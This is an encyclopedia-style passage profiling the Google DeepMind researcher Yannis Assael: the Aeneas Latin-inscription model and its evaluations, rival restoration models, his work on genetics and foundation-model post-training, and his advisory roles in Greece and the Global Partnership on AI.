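Aeneas searches the Latin Epigraphic Dataset, which combines three existing databases. The dataset contains 176,861 inscriptions from the seventh century BC to the eighth century AD, only about 5% of which have images. When an image is available, Aeneas uses it to help work out where the inscription came from, but it restores and dates inscriptions from the text alone.

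Aeneas can also restore a gap when the number of missing letters is unknown, such as when the edge of a stone has broken off. For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct restoration was among its top 20 suggestions 73% of the time when it was given the length and 58% of the time when it wasn't. It assigned 72% of inscriptions to the correct one of 62 Roman provinces, and its dates were on average within 13 years of historians' ranges.

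The team recruited 23 people who work with inscriptions, from master's students to professors, to test whether Aeneas helped in practice. The participants restored, placed and dated texts from a set of 60, first alone and then with either Aeneas's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions. Evans (2025), in *AI for the ancient world*, reports that the participants found the parallels useful starting points in 90% of cases and that their confidence in key tasks rose by 44%.

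Both figures are the participants' own judgements, but the study also measured accuracy. Historians working with Aeneas restored inscriptions and identified where they came from more accurately than either historians or Aeneas alone. For dating, The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* gives an average error of 31 years for historians alone, 14 for historians who had seen the parallels but not the date Aeneas predicted, and 13 for Aeneas alone.

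### The deeds of Augustus

The team's main example was the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his achievements, which survives in copies from around the empire. Historians disagree about when he composed it. Alison Cooley, a co-author and historian at the University of Warwick, points out in the university's *AI meets antiquity* that the text is also a hard test because it mentions many dates and places that have no bearing on its origin.

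Aeneas's predicted dates formed two peaks that match the two main scholarly theories, a small one at 10 to 1 BC and a larger one at AD 10 to 20, around the time of Augustus's death in AD 14. In the Science News article *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Assael called this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty". The prediction gives each theory a rough weight but doesn't settle the argument. The parallels Aeneas found may prove more useful to historians. They linked the inscription to Roman legal documents through shared political language, a connection that historians had not noticed, according to Science News.

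### Praise and doubts

Mary Beard, a Cambridge classicist who did not co-author the paper, called Aeneas an exciting "test run" that "promises to be transformative" in a statement printed by Fine Books Magazine (2025). She said that progress in the field had tended to depend on the memory and hunches of individual scholars. Anne Rogerson, a Latin scholar at the University of Sydney, described the system's output as "a rational guess rather than a wild stab in the dark".

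Evans, who works on ancient history at Macquarie University, also valued the search for parallels and expected it to help specialists look beyond their usual regions and periods. But Evans thought that restoring gaps of unknown length, though perhaps the most exciting feature, probably had the least practical value. Such a restoration is speculation, whether a person or a program produces it, and can mislead unwary readers.

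Jason Colavito, an author and independent researcher, tried Aeneas on about two-thirds of a complete first-century inscription from Germany. The Debrief reports that it got the style and approximate date right and filled in common words, but was "not even close" on proper names and numbers. This was a single test, but the result fits how the system works, because a model can learn the many formulas repeated in Roman inscriptions far more easily than it can predict a particular soldier's name. Colavito also complained that users have to type in the text and estimate the gaps themselves. The online version did not accept images at the time.

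The team describes the results as starting points for research. Evans agrees and adds that scholars still need to check them against reference works and, ideally, the original object.

### A growing field

Assael and Sommerschield also contributed to a 2023 survey of the wider field, *Machine Learning for Ancient Languages*. They and John Pavlopoulos of the Athens group are the first three of its ten authors, according to the University of Nottingham's publication list. In 2024 Pavlopoulos was the lead editor of the proceedings of the first workshop on the subject. The proceedings included papers on Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, and on Chinese oracle bones.

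By 2026 other groups had overtaken the team's systems at restoring Greek. In *Stoicheia*, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) tested their model against Ithaca and the newer Greek model that Google DeepMind released with Aeneas, using the same 3,000 gaps from inscriptions that none of the three had been trained on. Stoicheia's top prediction was correct 74.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for Ithaca and 64.0% for the newer model. The difference between the two Google DeepMind models was not statistically significant. Ithaca's score was close to the 61.8% that its creators had reported.

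Cullhed and Thörn Cleland also tested the models on six inscriptions that scholars had edited after the developers collected their training data. All three models did worse on these. Ithaca scored 48.4%, the newer Google DeepMind model 53.0% and Stoicheia 64.4%. Six inscriptions are a small sample, but newly edited texts are closer to what an epigrapher would use the models for.

In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that tests of earlier systems contain too many gaps of one to three characters, which experts can fill without help. Ithaca's published scores already give equal weight to every gap length from one to ten characters, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to them, but they don't cover longer gaps. When McGovern and colleagues extended the test to 20 characters, again with equal weights, Ithaca's top-20 accuracy on stone inscriptions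 was 24.1%, against 39.3% for their own much larger model. They tested the 2022 version of Ithaca, not the newer model. They also object that Ithaca must be given the exact number of missing letters, which is often impossible to tell, especially on papyrus.

Another group chose Aeneas for its experiments in *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026), partly because it can handle gaps of unknown length. Many other ancient languages lack the data needed to train such a model. Armenian, for example, has no comparable model and no collection of inscriptions as large as those used to train Ithaca and Aeneas, according to *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026).

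## Present role, honours, public service and stated views

Alongside the inscriptions project, Assael has done other research at Google DeepMind and taken on three advisory roles for the Greek state. His most recent public biography, from the April 2026 Delphi Economic Forum (an annual policy and business conference), lists him as a Staff Research Scientist.

### Career at Google DeepMind

Assael probably joined DeepMind in about 2017, since he had worked there for four years when SBS published its 2021 news item *Four Greek scientists in Forbes 2021 "30 under 30"*. He also co-founded LipNet.ai in 2017, so the start-up was probably independent only briefly.

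In 2021 he was a Senior Research Scientist, according to the University of Oxford's *Department alumnus Yannis Assael featured in Forbes 30 under 30 list*. He had become a Staff Research Scientist, the next rank up at Google, by the time of his alumni interview with the university. The interview is undated, but Assael mentions that Ithaca was on the cover of *Nature* "in March", which suggests 2022. He was therefore probably promoted in 2021 or 2022.

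He has also worked on genetics at the company. He and nine others wrote a 2021 paper, led by Žiga Avsec, on Enformer, a network that predicts how active genes will be from the DNA in and around them. Like Ithaca, Enformer is a transformer, and its attention mechanism lets it take account of DNA far from the gene it affects. Assael included this work in a July 2024 talk at the Hellenic Institute of Advanced Studies. The slides, *Predicting the past with deep neural networks*, by Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2024), introduce it by describing DNA as a sequence of "words".

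### Foundation models

The 2026 Delphi biography adds "foundational model evaluations and post-training" to the fields listed in the forum's 2025 version. Foundation models, best known as the models behind chatbots, are large models trained on very varied data and usable for many tasks. In the 2024 talk, Assael compared the amount of text they learn from with the much smaller amount used by his own systems. The Greek inscriptions in the PHI collection would fill a printed book 40 centimetres thick, while a modern language dataset would fill one 60 kilometres thick.

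Assael included evaluations of Gemini, Google's main family of foundation models, in his 2024 talk. Evaluation means testing a model to find what it can do and where it fails. Developers use the results to choose between versions and to look for dangerous abilities before release. As with Ithaca, a fair test needs questions the model did not see in training.

Post-training makes a foundation model useful to people. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. It picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it may respond to a question by adding more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers usually begin post-training by showing the model examples of good answers. In one common method, they then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer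 a score r that predicts those choices:

Probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function that DIAL used for its messages. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The reward model's scores serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the main model more likely to produce answers that people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, so developers can reward correct answers without asking people to compare them.

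Assael has used reinforcement learning since his first papers on communicating agents. The biography has no details of what he has contributed to post-training, or to which models.

### Forbes and MIT lists

In 2021 *Forbes* included Assael in the Science and Healthcare section of its 30 Under 30 list for Europe. He was one of four Greek scientists in the section, according to SBS.

The other honour regularly listed in his biographies is a place on the European list of Innovators Under 35, an award run by *MIT Technology Review*. His undated Innovators Under 35 profile places him in the artificial intelligence and robotics category. He most likely received the award in 2022 or early 2023, since the profile mentions the *Nature* cover of March 2022 and his Delphi biography for April 2023 already includes the award.

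### Adviser to the Ministry of Digital Governance

Assael's 2023 Delphi biography mentions no public role in Greece, but by April 2025 he was a special adviser on AI to the country's Ministry of Digital Governance, which runs the state's online services.

He had already appeared in public with the minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, on 26 April 2024, when they were the two speakers at a discussion of AI at NOESIS, a science centre in Thessaloniki. It was the first of eight discussions the centre planned for its 20th anniversary, under the ministry's auspices. NOESIS's *AI Talks* (2024) introduces Assael only as a scientist, as does the biography for a talk he gave in Athens a week earlier. He therefore probably became an adviser between spring 2024 and April 2025, although biographies written for science events could have left the role out.

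His biographies give the title but don't describe the work. The ministry's field has grown since he took the post. Greece now has a law, 5321/2026, for applying the AI Act, the European Union's main legislation on artificial intelligence. According to the OECD, the law names the enforcement authorities, creates a register of AI systems used by public bodies, and sets up a regulatory sandbox where developers can test new systems under official supervision. There is no evidence that Assael helped to draft it.

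### The national research council

Assael's best-documented appointment is to the National Council for Research, Technology and Innovation (ESETEK, from its Greek initials). It is the state's highest advisory body on strategy in those three areas, according to the University of Piraeus' *Professor Dimitrios D. Vergados appointed new member of the National Council*. The minister of development and his deputy appointed Assael on 28 May 2025, in a decision that Greece's Government Gazette (2025) published on 2 June. His three-year term is renewable.

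He joined when almost the whole council was replaced. Eight members of the previous council resigned in writing between 26 January and 10 February 2025, including its president, the Harvard biologist Spyros Artavanis-Tsakonas, and Angelos Chaniotis, a historian of ancient Greece at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The council then had too few members to meet legally. The ministers' decision does not give the reasons for the resignations.

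The new council has 15 members, most of them academics, in fields including civil engineering, plastic surgery and philosophy. Assael is the only member who works for a major AI developer. He sits on the smaller of the council's two committees, which deals with innovation and start-ups. The committee's other members include the president of the Greek technology companies' association and the managing director of Endeavor Greece, an organisation that supports entrepreneurs.

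The previous council met online 24 times in 2023 and 2024, according to ESETEK's report on its work (2025). If the new council keeps a similar pace, membership is a regular commitment.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Assael is also Greece's delegate to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Fifteen founding members, including the United States, India and the European Union, launched it in 2020 to promote the responsible development and use of AI. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. GPAI now has 46 member countries as well as the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. It cannot make laws. Its members produce research and policy proposals based on the OECD's AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019.

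Three bodies run the partnership. Ministers and senior representatives of other groups set its general direction in the Council, which met in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). The Plenary makes most decisions, meeting twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy papers and admit new countries. Between those meetings, a smaller Steering Group prepares proposals and coordinates projects. More than 500 specialists also contribute through working groups.

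Greece joined GPAI in 2024, and Assael was Greece's delegate by April 2025. In an interview around that time with ANA-MPA, the Greek national news agency, he said he had recently been elected to the "Steering Committee", presumably the Steering Group. As a member, he helps prepare GPAI's proposals as well as discuss them.

### AI as a partner to experts

Of his stated views, Assael has explained most fully those on how AI should work with specialists. The principles in his 2024 slides include "Synergy - not substitution", giving users visual explanations of a system's output, and making the system freely available. He also recommends keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews what the system produces and makes the decision.

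Ithaca follows these principles closely, with its free website, ranked suggestions and saliency maps. By July 2024 more than 80 teachers in Europe were using it in class. Assael and colleagues suggested that the approach could extend to any language, ancient or modern, and help identify forged objects.

The tests of Ithaca and Aeneas support the idea that historians and AI models work well together when restoring texts. The evidence is weaker for dating, where historians using Aeneas's parallels did no better than Aeneas alone. Historians' judgement may still matter in ways that average error doesn't measure, such as noticing when a prediction rests on a later copy or a misread name.

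In the Oxford interview, Assael recalls that his field was far from ancient history, but that he and his friend "immediately" saw how they could cooperate. He advises students to take on challenges, adapt quickly and use the university to meet people they would not otherwise reach.

### The "greater good"

Assael told the University of Oxford, "My drive is creativity and to contribute and expand the greater good." He chose computer science because it could solve complex problems and automate processes, and so help society on a larger scale. He later turned to machine learning for the same reason. In 2021 he told reporters that he tries to deal with problems nobody has yet solved.

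The phrase "greater good" appears in most of his biographies and in the title of a talk, "AI for the Greater Good", at the Athens Science Festival on 19 April 2024. The programme covered speech technology and its medical uses, genetics and ancient culture. These examples give a fair idea of what he means, but in the Oxford interview he does not define the phrase or discuss how to weigh benefits against harms. The festival's organisers wrote the headline announcing the talk, *Yannis Assael is not afraid of AI* (2024).

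### AI in Greece

Assael told ANA-MPA that Greece, his home country, now takes an active part in the international debate on AI and is no longer just an observer. He pointed to its membership of GPAI and its seat on the EU's AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act. In his experience, other countries have responded well to Greece's technical contributions.

Assael was especially enthusiastic about Pharos, one of the first seven "AI factories" in Europe. These centres give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers, data and expert help. He said he had followed Pharos from some of the first discussions to its implementation within a few months, which convinced him that "things are happening" in Greece. He expected Pharos to strengthen the country's start-ups, and he expected a new supercomputer, Daedalus, to play a decisive part in the coming years.

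Assael knows these projects first-hand, but he also represents the country whose progress he is describing. Most of his evidence is about Greece joining organisations and setting up infrastructure. It will take longer to see whether Greek companies and researchers benefit.

### Risk and regulation

In these interviews and slides, Assael does not say how dangerous advanced AI might be or how strictly governments should regulate it. He has taken part in events on related subjects, but the published programmes give only the topics, not what he said. The 2024 discussion with Papastergiou was due to cover how people can protect themselves as AI spreads. At Delphi in April 2025 he was on the programme for two panels, one about "AI Risk and Strategic Decision-Making" and the other about whether France's AI strategy could be a model for Greece and the EU. His employer's positions and his work on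 evaluations are not reliable guides to his own opinion.
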